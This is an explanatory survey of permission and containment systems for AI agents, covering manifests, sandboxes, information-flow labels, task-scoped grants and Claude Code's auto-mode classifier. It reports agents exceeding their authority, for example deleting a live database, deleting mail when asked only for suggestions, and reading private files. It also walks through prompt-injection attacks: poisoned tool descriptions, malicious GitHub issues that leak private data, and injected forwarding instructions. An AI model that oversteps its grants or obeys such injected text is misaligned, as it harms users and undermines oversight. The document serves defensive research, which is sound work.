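Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound's fixed vocabulary by collecting 16 uses of AI agents from the research literature and working out which Android permissions each would need. They dropped permissions for phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged some that overlapped. They also added entries for desktop computers, such as environment variables and the clipboard.

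After the user approves specific folders, variables and web hosts, AgentBound runs the server in a Docker container where it can access only those. Each approved folder is either read-only or writable. The rest of the disk isn't in the container, so no prompt can get the server to open it.

To limit network access, AgentBound first installs the server's package, then looks up the IP addresses of the approved hosts, adds them to the container's firewall and blocks all other traffic. Code that runs during installation can therefore still contact any address. Several websites can also share one IP address, so approving one may let traffic through to others. Both gaps look fixable. AgentBound could address the first, for example, by installing packages before attaching the user's folders.

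The detailed limits currently cover files, environment variables and the network, which are what most servers use. Access to a camera or microphone would be all or nothing. The container also depends on Docker and the operating system, and a flaw in either could let a server escape. The container adds less than half a second when a server starts and less than a millisecond to each later operation, so speed is not an obstacle.

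### Whether software can write the manifests

MCP servers don't yet come with AgentBound manifests, so Bühler and colleagues built a tool to generate them. One language model reads a server's code and documentation and drafts five manifests, and a stronger model merges them. The researchers ran it on 296 of the 300 PulseMCP servers with the most stars on GitHub.

They posted 96 of the results on GitHub and asked the servers' developers to check them. About 74% of the posts got no response. Developers accepted 17 manifests, rejected 4 and were still discussing another 4. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is therefore 17 out of 21. Even if the developers who answered were typical, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%. No developer reported a missing permission, but a developer who replies "All seems correct!" to an automated message may not have rechecked the code.

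Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched these on 787 of 816 yes-or-no choices (96.5%). Most of those choices were easy, since hardly any server uses the camera or Bluetooth, and a blank manifest would probably have matched on about 80%. By a stricter measure, 28 of the 48 manifests matched exactly. Of the 29 errors, 23 were missing permissions, which are safer than extra ones because the server fails visibly instead of gaining access. But a user whose servers keep failing may turn enforcement off.

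An approver may learn very little from even a perfectly accurate manifest. Of the 296 servers, 83.1% declared outgoing network access, 79.6% declared reading environment variables and 74.1% declared reading files. At least 57% therefore declared both file reading and network access, which together are enough to steal a file. A warning about that pair would appear on most popular servers. A safe server differs from a dangerous one in which folder it reads and which host it contacts, and the user usually sees those only after choosing the server.

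### The attacks AgentBound stopped and missed

Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that steals the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. Without AgentBound, the server read the key and sent it out. When they blocked only the network, it read the key but couldn't send it. When they also limited its file access, it couldn't read the key.

In a test with 14 attacks from two public collections, AgentBound stopped eight and missed five. The remaining one combined several attacks, only some of which AgentBound could stop.

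AgentBound's clearest success is against a tampered Google Maps server. The server's code appears to contact Google's maps service, but one function assembles a different address from a list of character codes. Because the address never appears in readable form, someone skimming the code could easily miss it. The user had approved only Google's address, so the firewall blocked the other one without AgentBound having to detect the trick.

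An enforced manifest can fail when one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. In one example, a server tells the time, but the description the model reads to learn what its tool does contains an extra instruction. It tells the agent to redirect any cryptocurrency transfer made with a separate wallet tool to a "privacy proxy", an address chosen by the attacker. If the agent complies, it calls the wallet tool with that address, and the wallet server contacts the same payment service as for any other transfer. Both servers do only what the user has approved, so the manifest does not stop the payment to the attacker.

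AgentBound also missed an attack that inserted database commands into a messaging server's input, because that server needs database access to work. Two of the other missed attacks planted instructions that affected only the model, and the last exploited a flaw that didn't involve files, network or other system resources.

The conditions were favorable because the researchers wrote or checked the manifests themselves and a tester gave consent for each run. The results therefore show how well the container works when the manifest is right and the approver is paying attention. Fourteen examples are also too few to estimate a success rate for real attacks.

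Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, ran a larger test of a similar system. Their manifests cover skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They took 50 skills from SkillInject, a public benchmark that pairs safe skills with tampered versions. Each skill had two of these, one with a malicious instruction blended into the normal steps and one with an obvious instruction. Three coding agents then ran all 100 tampered versions with and without enforcement:

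| Agent | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, enforced | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 67 | 45 | 39 of 42 | 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI | 36 | 10 | 40 of 41 | 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code | 5 | 3 | 29 of 41 | 29 of 41 |

Enforcement cut successful attacks from 108 to 58 out of 300. Codex gained the most protection but was also the only agent to complete fewer tasks, probably because some manifests lacked permissions that its legitimate work needed. The task figures come only from runs with blended instructions.

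The system approved every declared permission automatically, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks. But the researchers wrote the manifests from the clean version of each skill, and a malicious developer who writes their own manifest can declare whatever permissions the attack needs.

Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the clean skill already had. In one, an email skill included an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring", which takes the same permissions as sending one email. Another replaced politically sensitive words in a document that the agent had permission to edit.

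### How harm stays inside a grant

Both of those attacks give a permitted tool harmful arguments, as the altered payment address did. This problem grows as more tools can change things. A tool that only looks up exchange rates has few dangerous arguments, but a tool that sends money can be directed to any bank account. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a finding that the share of MCP tools that act on the outside world rose from 27% to 65% in the fifteen months to February 2026.

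An agent can also do harm by combining permitted tools. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes an attack on GitHub's official MCP server. A user asks an agent to deal with the open issues in a public repository. In one issue, someone praises the project and suggests improving its README by adding personal information about the author and a list of their other projects. The agent lists the author's repositories, opens the README in each, finds personal details in a private one and writes them into the public one. The user's access key allows all of these calls.

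*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this "semantic privilege escalation" and points out that checking one call at a time can't detect it. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) reports that 27.2% of MCP servers offered at least one tool an attacker could use in such a chain, and that nearly every category of server included the necessary capabilities.

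A general-purpose tool, such as a shell or a Python interpreter, can make the other limits ineffective because it lets the agent do almost anything, as do the broad allow rules that Claude Code users write. Some of the servers Bühler and colleagues examined control a phone through a developer utility and can use it to make calls. The accurate manifest entry for these servers is permission to run system commands, which doesn't mention phone calls and allows much else. A container still limits what such a tool can reach, but inside the container the list of tools no longer restricts the agent.

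In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much harm an attacker could do using only the tools an agent had been granted. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely and checked whether those tools were enough to reach the attacker's goal. A language model chose the tools separately for each task, so each grant was narrower than a manifest that has to serve every task.

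On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 11 to 28 tools per setting, these lists ruled out 83–87% of the attacks. On Toolathlon, whose tasks are longer and draw on more than 600 tools, they ruled out only 32.4% of 212 attacks. The gap probably has more to do with how the attacks were designed than with the number of tools. AgentDojo's attacks often need a tool unrelated to the user's task, while Tiffany and colleagues wrote the Toolathlon attacks to use the task's own tools. One of them gets an agent that is compiling interview feedback to change a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The lower figure therefore better indicates what an attacker can do if they know which tools the agent has.

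The researchers' own system, Sapien, also limits the arguments and the order of calls, and it ruled out 64.6% of the Toolathlon attacks. Of the rest, 84% depended on meaning, such as whether a summary was honest. These figures leave out the hardest case, which is unrestricted access to the code and terminal tools that many coding agents rely on. The researchers barred every agent from a tool that runs arbitrary Python code and made Sapien restrict which terminal commands each task could use, because such "almighty tools" would have given the agent nearly unlimited powers.

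### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. For example, a sentence planted in a supplier's email may cause a shop's payment agent to change the shop's payout account, which the supplier can't change directly. The payment service then receives a valid request from an authorized agent.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, applies the idea to all language models. It calls them "inherently confusable" because they don't distinguish instructions from data.

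If the model can be confused, the software around it has to check the model's tool calls. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined whether three popular toolkits for building agents do this: the general-purpose LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for handling payments. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent gets, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are allowed. They may check that an account number has the right format, but an attacker's account number would pass that check.

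In a simulated shop, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a tool call that changed the payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the shop's list of verified accounts. ScopeGate also enforces a maximum amount and refuses any tool that isn't on its list. A bug in an early version let through a value that wasn't a number, because the check rejected only amounts above the maximum and such a value didn't count as above it.

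The audit covers default settings in public code, and developers can add such checks themselves. Stripe may also run further checks on its own servers. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the malicious call by hand, so the demonstration doesn't show how often a model would produce one. A companion test of 27 models suggests such calls wouldn't be rare. When an injected instruction was disguised as part of the user's task, cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, and flagship models in 19%.

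Lists of approved values work well when somebody knows the right values in advance. A shop has one or two payout accounts and can keep a list of them where the model can't edit it. An email assistant has to write to new people all the time, so its owner must either keep updating the list or allow any recipient. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes another checker of this kind, concedes that limits on arguments reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

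### Limits the agent has only been told about

A coding agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database during an unenforced code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Bühler and colleagues cite the case as one of insufficient isolation, because the agent still had access to the database.

Users rely on such rules whenever they describe the limits of a job in words. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, measured how well agents follow them. In its opening example, a user asks an agent only to suggest emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. She loses nothing important.

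The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority. For each task, they specified in advance which actions would go too far. They designed the test environment to allow those actions, but made sure every task could be completed without them. They ran every task on four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

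Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 setups. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). Agents that asked the user something before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't, although this doesn't prove that asking caused the difference.

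The 19.2% comes from tasks taken from or modeled on cases where an agent had already gone wrong, so it isn't a rate for everyday work. It could also be too low for these tasks, since the researchers counted only the violations they had listed beforehand. The study does show that an instruction alone often fails to restrain current agents, even when nobody is attacking them. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when the environment contained a malicious instruction (17.6%).

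Much of this may be because users don't state the limits fully. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks each. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old test files but doesn't mention that some belong to a colleague. The agents made changes outside the permitted scope in 13, 54 and 24 tasks respectively. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating whose files, which environment and which part of the software the agent could touch. In 384 reruns, no agent attempted an action outside those limits.

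This result means that instructions deserve more credit than the 19.2% suggests. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions the agents had originally attempted across all tests, 132 broke rules that were not in the request or in anything else the agent had read. But the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which few real requests are. The maintenance tasks also contained no attacker. A well-written limit helps an agent that is trying to comply, but an injected instruction may lead it to ignore the limit. *SafeClawBench* (2026) notes that a policy in the prompt can tell a model to refuse but can't enforce file permissions or network limits.

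Enforced limits would have prevented some of the violations in the Northeastern study. With read-only access to her mail, Emily's agent couldn't have deleted anything. In another run, a user asked for a sales target from the agent's workspace, and the agent left the workspace and read a private finance file. A container like AgentBound's would not have included that file. But if Emily also uses the agent to clear out her inbox, her manifest has to allow deletion, and on days when she wants only advice, only her instructions keep the agent from deleting mail.

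### Capping the damage

A defender of manifests can accept all these failures and argue that a manifest is meant to limit damage, not judge intent. The NCSC takes this view of prompt injection in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency advises developers to reduce the risk and the impact instead of hoping for a fix. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* adds that developers should constrain a model's actions with deterministic safeguards, meaning rules that give the same answer however persuasive the input is.

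An attacker who takes complete control of the documentation agent can spoil one README file, for example by adding a bad installation command, and can try to send the contents of the code folder to the one approved website. They can't read the user's passwords, delete the code or contact a server of their own. These limits hold whether the attacker used a poisoned web page, a tampered tool or a trick nobody has thought of yet, and they also hold if there is no attacker and the agent makes a mistake. A filter that tries to recognize malicious text can't guarantee this.

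A manifest gives much less protection when the agent is a general assistant. If it grants access to mail, payments, company files and a shell, the worst case includes harm to most of what the user would want to protect. The manifest still rules out some harm, but not the harm that matters most. It is therefore more valuable for an agent with a narrow job than for one with hundreds of tools, unless something narrows the grant for each task.

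Limits on quantity can reduce the damage an agent can do without taking any tools away. ScopeGate's maximum payment limits the cost of a fraudulent refund, even though it doesn't show whether a refund is legitimate. Similarly, a limit of twenty messages a day on an email tool would stop an attacker from forwarding most of an inbox, whereas a limit of five new addresses a day would still let them forward all of it to one address. Few manifests can express limits like these; AgentBound's entries, for example, can specify a host but not an amount.

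Some risks will remain too high under any workable cap. The NCSC, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, advises that a language model may not be a good fit for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### What information-flow rules add

*Scan Before You Install* (2026) points out that permission to read data doesn't limit where a program sends it. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling data and checking the labels whenever the agent tries to act.

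Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two labels. One records who may read a piece of data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, a summary of both carries the label "Ben and Cara", because only they may read everything in it. The other label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and anything the agent derives from untrusted data is also untrusted. Two rules use these labels:

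- **Permitted flow:** The agent may send data only to people who may read it.
- **Trusted action:** The agent may act only if no untrusted data influenced its decision.

Consequential actions, such as payments, must satisfy the trusted-action rule. Tools that send data out must satisfy at least one of the two rules.

Both rules would block the final step of the GitHub attack. Anyone can read a public README but not the private one, and a stranger's issue prompted the decision to copy the text. The trusted-action rule would also stop a payout change prompted by a supplier's email. In both cases, the system only has to track where the text came from, without having to recognize it as malicious.

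The guarantee depends on somebody supplying accurate labels. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy, so the poisoned description on the time server would count as trusted unless somebody had labeled it untrusted. Ntousakis tries to make labeling easier by marking whole tools as handling confidential or public data. A gateway between the agent and its servers tracks the session and, once the agent has read the public issue, blocks it from opening a private repository. This stops the attack, but it would also stop a developer from having the agent fix private code using a public bug report. One label per tool doesn't always fit either, since GitHub's file-reading tool opens both public and private repositories.

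Such rules block legitimate work as well as attacks. According to Kolluri and colleagues, earlier systems reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the comparison with unprotected agents unfair, because many of those agents also have to ask a human before consequential actions. If the agent asks only when an action breaks a rule, basic information-flow control reduces approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks. Their own agent, which knows the rules and plans around them, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier information-flow system.

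It can also ask the user to vouch for a source. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But that approval also covers any item that an attacker added and the user overlooked.

The other difficulty is that labels accumulate. After an agent reads one confidential file, the system has to treat everything it writes afterwards as confidential, since nobody can tell which parts of the file influenced which words. An agent with many tools will soon be allowed to send almost nothing to anyone. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated dividing the work among several agents to slow this down in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Using more agents helped, and so did confining the sensitive tools to a few of them, but no arrangement prevented the labels from spreading.

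Someone therefore has to decide when to lift a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established kinds of exception. Declassification allows a specified release of confidential data, and endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. Both again require a person to judge requests, either directly or through a policy they wrote.

Information-flow rules also do little to stop an agent that oversteps on its own. Tiffany and colleagues point out that these systems approve any action that no untrusted data has influenced. If an agent has read only the company's own trusted records, the trusted-action rule would let it delete a colleague's test files along with the user's.

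## Task-specific grants and automated permission decisions

A manifest that covers every task allows far more than any one task needs. One proposal is to grant permissions for a single task and withdraw them afterwards. Another is to let software make most permission decisions. Products often combine the two, but either can fail without the other. Task-specific grants depend on someone working out what the task needs before an attacker can influence the answer, and on the permissions ending when they are no longer needed. Automated decisions depend on the software making good decisions, even when someone is trying to mislead it.

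### One email and 300 tools

Suppose a company connects 300 tools to an assistant. An employee asks it to answer an email from a customer who wants to meet next week. A system with task grants might narrow the agent's authority like this (the figures are invented):

| Limit | What it allows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | 240 of the 300 tools, with none for payments or user accounts | When an administrator changes it |
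| Tools exposed | Read a message, find free times, send a message | When the task ends |
| Permissions granted | Read this thread, see next week's free times, send one message to this customer | When the agent has replied, or after 20 minutes |

The manifest is the outer limit, so nothing in the email can give the agent a payment tool. Exposing just three tools protects the company only if the system also refuses calls to the other 237. The narrow permissions matter most against prompt injection. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent can't follow it, because its mail tool can send only to the customer. A malicious customer could still get private details from elsewhere in the thread, because the reply goes to them.

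The instruction "answer this email" gives little indication of what the answer will require. If the customer also asks for a copy of last year's contract, the agent needs a file tool, and it learns this only from the email, which an outsider wrote.

### Asking the user for each session

MiniScope, the system that picks scopes with an integer program, starts with no permissions and asks the user whenever the agent's plan needs more. Zhu and colleagues give the user four choices: "Always allow", "Allow once", "Allow this session" and "Don't allow". Each session begins with a copy of the user's permanent permissions. Anything the user approves for the session goes into the copy, which MiniScope discards when the session ends. The agent receives a session token instead of the user's real credentials, and MiniScope checks each call before forwarding it with the credentials attached.

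In the email example, the employee would see a request to read mail and later one to send it. If the agent tried to open the contract, the employee would also see a request for file access. These grants are broader than those in the table, because a session grant for sending mail covers any recipient.

In the simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of roughly 500 requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. That is between one and three confirmations a day, which is more than phone users faced but far fewer than a coding agent would require if the user had to approve every action. An assistant connected to many services would probably require more confirmations, at least at first.

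The range must exclude the simulated user who always chose "Always allow", because that user had to confirm only the first few requests. A user who does this turns every task grant into a standing permission and soon has the equivalent of a broad list of install-time permissions.

### Rules that change as the agent reads

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes narrower grants that a language model writes and revises during the task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

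In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The agent finds that the list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting messages. Once the agent has found the name, the model restricts posting to that recipient.

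One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model is fooled, it proposes a policy update that adds the tool for sending email. Progent compares the calls that the old and new policies allow using an SMT solver, a program that can check whether one set of logical conditions implies another. It applies a narrower policy automatically but requires approval for a broader one. An update that drops one permission and adds another must also count as broader, or an attacker could replace a harmless permission with a dangerous one without approval.

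On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on ASB, another benchmark, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, but these include the hardest decisions. Alice's list and the stranger's instruction both arrive as text in an email and both lead to a request for more access, so a human approver has to tell them apart. Progent can also refuse every request for more access automatically, but then the agent could never have finished Alice's list.

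*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The approval step guards against this unless the owner has set it to accept everything, which Progent also permits. The paper's other objection still holds, because Progent checks only tool calls and can't stop an email with injected instructions from putting a false statement in the summary the user reads.

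### A limit fixed before the agent reads anything

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that sets a coding agent's maximum permissions before the agent opens any file that an outsider could have written. A language model predicts which files the task must read or change and which commands it must run, using only the user's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed list and stores it where the model can't edit it. CapScope then gives each sub-agent only the part of the list that its job requires.

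Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix some failing tests. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. An attacker has planted an instruction in the test output to add a new signing key to one of the source files, which would let the attacker forge logins. Fixing the tests requires changing source files, so a limit for the whole task would allow this edit. CapScope blocks it because the sub-agent that reads the test output has no permission to write.

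Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs, with a malicious instruction planted in one of five places. They ran each combination three times, for 75 runs under each kind of limit:

| Limit on the agents | Runs in which the attack worked | Repairs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 |
| One grant per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 |
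| CapScope, with a separate grant per agent | 3 | 68 |

The shared task grant stopped far fewer attacks than its advocates might hope, because the attacks used ordinary project operations, such as writing to a project file, that the grant often had to allow for the repair to work. Dividing the grant among agents stopped most of the remaining attacks. The experiment used one inexpensive model and very small projects, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other settings. But all four conditions used the same model, tasks and division of labor, so the comparison between them is fairly convincing.

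CapScope took more than twice as long as the unrestricted agents on average (316 seconds against 145), partly because the model often kept retrying blocked actions. Two of its seven repair failures happened because the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the source code. A user could have approved the missing permission, but the experiment didn't allow this. CapScope also doesn't keep data confidential. Search commands can read files outside an agent's permitted folders, and running a project's tests also runs whatever code the project contains.

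An email assistant built this way would set its access limits before opening the customer's message. The request for the contract would fall outside those limits, so the employee would have to approve the extra access. Asking for approval then is sensible because an outsider's text has just changed what the agent is trying to do. But the employee would be asked very often, since people commonly write emails to request things.

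### Permissions that outlive their use

An agent may keep a permission for the rest of the task after last using it. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting the permissions the agent holds but doesn't need at each step.

Suppose answering the email takes three steps (read the message, find a free time, send the reply), each with its own permission. If the agent receives all three permissions at the start and keeps them, it has two unneeded permissions at every step, for a total of 6. If it receives each one when first needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission also expires after its step, the total is 0. Waiting to grant permissions keeps the agent from holding those for later steps, but it still holds those from earlier steps until they expire.

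Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 simulated workflows of four to seven steps. Granting all permissions at the start gave an average of 26, granting them on demand gave 13, and having them expire after each step gave 0. Leftover permissions accounted for 13 of the 26 and for all 13 of the on-demand average. MCP's step-up authorization works like granting on demand.

They also gave a small model, Qwen2 7B, a simulated mail task. After the model sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outside address. The model tried to send the second message in all 12 attack runs. It succeeded in all nine runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three where permissions expired after each step. This demonstration covered only one task and one model. The expiring permissions also relied on the researchers knowing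 exactly what each step required, which a real system would have to work out.

After an agent's permission to open a contract expires, the contract's text is still in the model's context, and the agent can leak it through any channel it gets later. Parkinson and colleagues address this with elastic least privilege, a proposal that gives an agent a small baseline of permissions and lets it borrow more within limits its owner has set. Each borrowed permission expires, and while it lasts it uses up a budget that slowly refills.

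The price of borrowing a permission rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or make external changes. The price is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination already present. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three present and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third regardless of price. The session keeps a record of what the agent has been exposed to even after the permissions expire.

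In the worked example, an agent reading public bug reports encounters a malicious instruction and starts obtaining temporary access to private code repositories, one a minute. Each grant uses more of the agent's budget than the last, and not enough remains for a ninth. The system refuses the agent's attempts to publish what it has found, even after its access to the private repositories has ended. The budget limits how much the agent can read, but only the ban on this combination of permissions stops the leak.

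Parkinson and colleagues chose the example's numbers for illustration and haven't tested the idea on real agents. They acknowledge that the ban would also block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project. It would severely restrict email. For example, sending a customer a reply with a contract attached combines untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside recipient, so the system would refuse it unless the owner made an exception.

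### Predicting what the user would say

Task-specific grants reduce what each approval covers, but someone still has to approve them. Phone researchers had already considered having software do this. In the study with instrumented phones, Wijesekera and colleagues trained a model to predict which uses of data each person would want to block. In a later paper, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera and others explored granting permissions automatically based on such preferences.

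This approach assumes that people's decisions are consistent enough to predict and that their past decisions are a good guide to what the software should allow. Agents are a harder case than phones, because they keep encountering new kinds of data.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea for agents in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tools. Their system predicted each person's decisions from that person's other answers, some background information and the choices of similar people.

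The system was right 85.1% of the time. A program that approved every request would have been right 69% of the time, because that was the share of approvals in the test data. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the system's accuracy was only 66.9%. It rose to 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier queries, so most of the system's value came from using the person's own decisions.

When the system decided only the requests where its confidence was high, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those were 25.9% of all requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 wrong and leave 741 to the user. If it decided all 1,000, it would get about 149 wrong. Currently, interrupting the user less often means accepting more mistakes.

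The test was also easier than real use. Participants could tell the assistant to ask again next time, and they chose this for more than half of the data that tasks needed. Wu and colleagues excluded these answers and tested only "always" and "never". The system was least accurate on some of the most sensitive data, at 59.1% for payment details and 63.6% for employment details. For payment details, it mostly refused requests people would have approved, which is annoying but fairly safe. For employment details and travel history, it approved 28.6% of the requests people would have refused.

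A system trained to predict people's permission decisions would copy their mistakes, even if its predictions were perfect. When the assistant asked for data that participants wrongly thought a task needed, they shared it about 78% of the time.

### How Claude Code's auto mode checks an action

The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode makes a different judgment. This check, called the classifier, considers whether an action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, each action goes through these steps, with some exceptions:

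1. Fixed rules written by the user or an administrator can allow the action, block it or require a prompt.
2. If no rule applies, Claude Code approves the action automatically if it only reads data or edits files in the working folder.
3. The classifier reviews everything else.

Claude Code applies fixed rules before the classifier, so the classifier can't approve something that a rule blocks. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules, such as the one that allows every command beginning with `python`, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier.

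The classifier has its own rules, written in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Auto mode config* explains that some rules are absolute and that the user can override others by asking for the exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which can overwrite work that others have saved, but "force-push this branch" does.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions, but not the files and web pages the agent has read. Instructions in a malicious web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly. At launch, Anthropic also withheld the agent's own explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks information it needs. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the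 job or made it up.

In Anthropic's launch tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic has since changed the default model, so these rates may be out of date. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

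When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts prompting the user again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. If nobody is there to answer, the action doesn't run, but the agent can continue with other work.

### Fixed rules against model-based judges

Critics of model-based judges object mainly to the lack of a guarantee. Zhu and colleagues argue that a model can misinterpret an instruction to follow least privilege or be manipulated by an attack designed for it. A low miss rate also protects less than it seems to when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt to steal data had an independent 5.7% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be about 16% in three attempts and 69% in 20. Real attempts probably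 aren't independent, because the classifier is likely to treat similar commands alike. But an attacker can look for a kind of command that the classifier misjudges, and a test on a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure that risk.

Supporters of model-based judges can reply that fixed rules fit open-ended work badly. Someone has to write them in advance, and a rule can't distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one they didn't. Rules about commands can also fail on small differences in wording. Anthropic's example is a rule that requires a prompt before any command starting with `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository. The rule doesn't match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing from another folder.

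Defenders of fixed rules can reasonably reply to that example that the rule belongs in the agent's access token. If the token doesn't allow changes to the repository, the push fails no matter how the agent writes the command. But this doesn't help when the agent sometimes needs to push. Asking the user each time would be a compromise, but people in the planted-command study caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automated check did.

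Judges can also miss limits that users state in conversation. If someone tells Claude "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes even where its default rules would allow them. But it finds that limit by rereading the conversation at every check, so the limit can be lost in a long session, when Claude Code may shorten the history and drop the message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

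### The manifest as a ceiling

Fixed rules work best for actions that no task should ever include, and judges are more useful for actions that are right for one task and wrong for another. It therefore makes sense to let the judge refuse actions that the manifest allows, but not approve any that it forbids. In the email example, a fooled judge might let the agent send the contract to the wrong person, but it couldn't let the agent pay anyone.

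Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes such a design for companies. The employee's role limits which permissions the agent can have, a classifier picks the ones for the current task, and company policy forbids certain combinations. Noyan hasn't tested the whole design but has built a set of 600 artificial office tasks for testing it. At first, 46 tasks needed a permission that the employee's role didn't allow. Revising the policy and the tasks together reduced that number to 3, which suggests that even carefully written role limits need testing against the work people do.

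The main objection is that the ceiling of a general assistant is too high to matter much. If an agent must be able to read mail, open company files and write to strangers, the judge decides every case in which a stranger might receive a company file. The ceiling can help more if it forbids combinations of permissions as well as single ones, or if the company splits the work among agents with lower ceilings, as CapScope does. But bans on combinations block ordinary correspondence, and splitting the work can slow it down or leave an agent without a permission it needs.

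An organization must also make sure users can't raise the limit it sets on an agent's permissions. In Claude Code, a developer's own exception can override some of the organization's instructions to the classifier, but not a fixed block in the organization's managed settings.

### Contesting a decision that no person made

When software decides whether to approve an action, the user needs a record of the decision and some way to reverse it, because there is no human approver to question later.

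For most refusals, Claude Code gives a reason and a way to retry. It lists the actions that the classifier blocked, and the user can mark one for another try. In most sessions, the reason is only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The user can print the rule's full wording, but that doesn't explain why the classifier applied it to the action.

Wrong approvals do more harm than wrong refusals but are harder to contest. A refusal interrupts the work, which gives the user a reason to look into it, while an approved action runs without interruption and the user may find it only by reading the session or noticing the damage. A company could have someone review a random sample of approvals to catch some of these mistakes and estimate the error rate on its own work.

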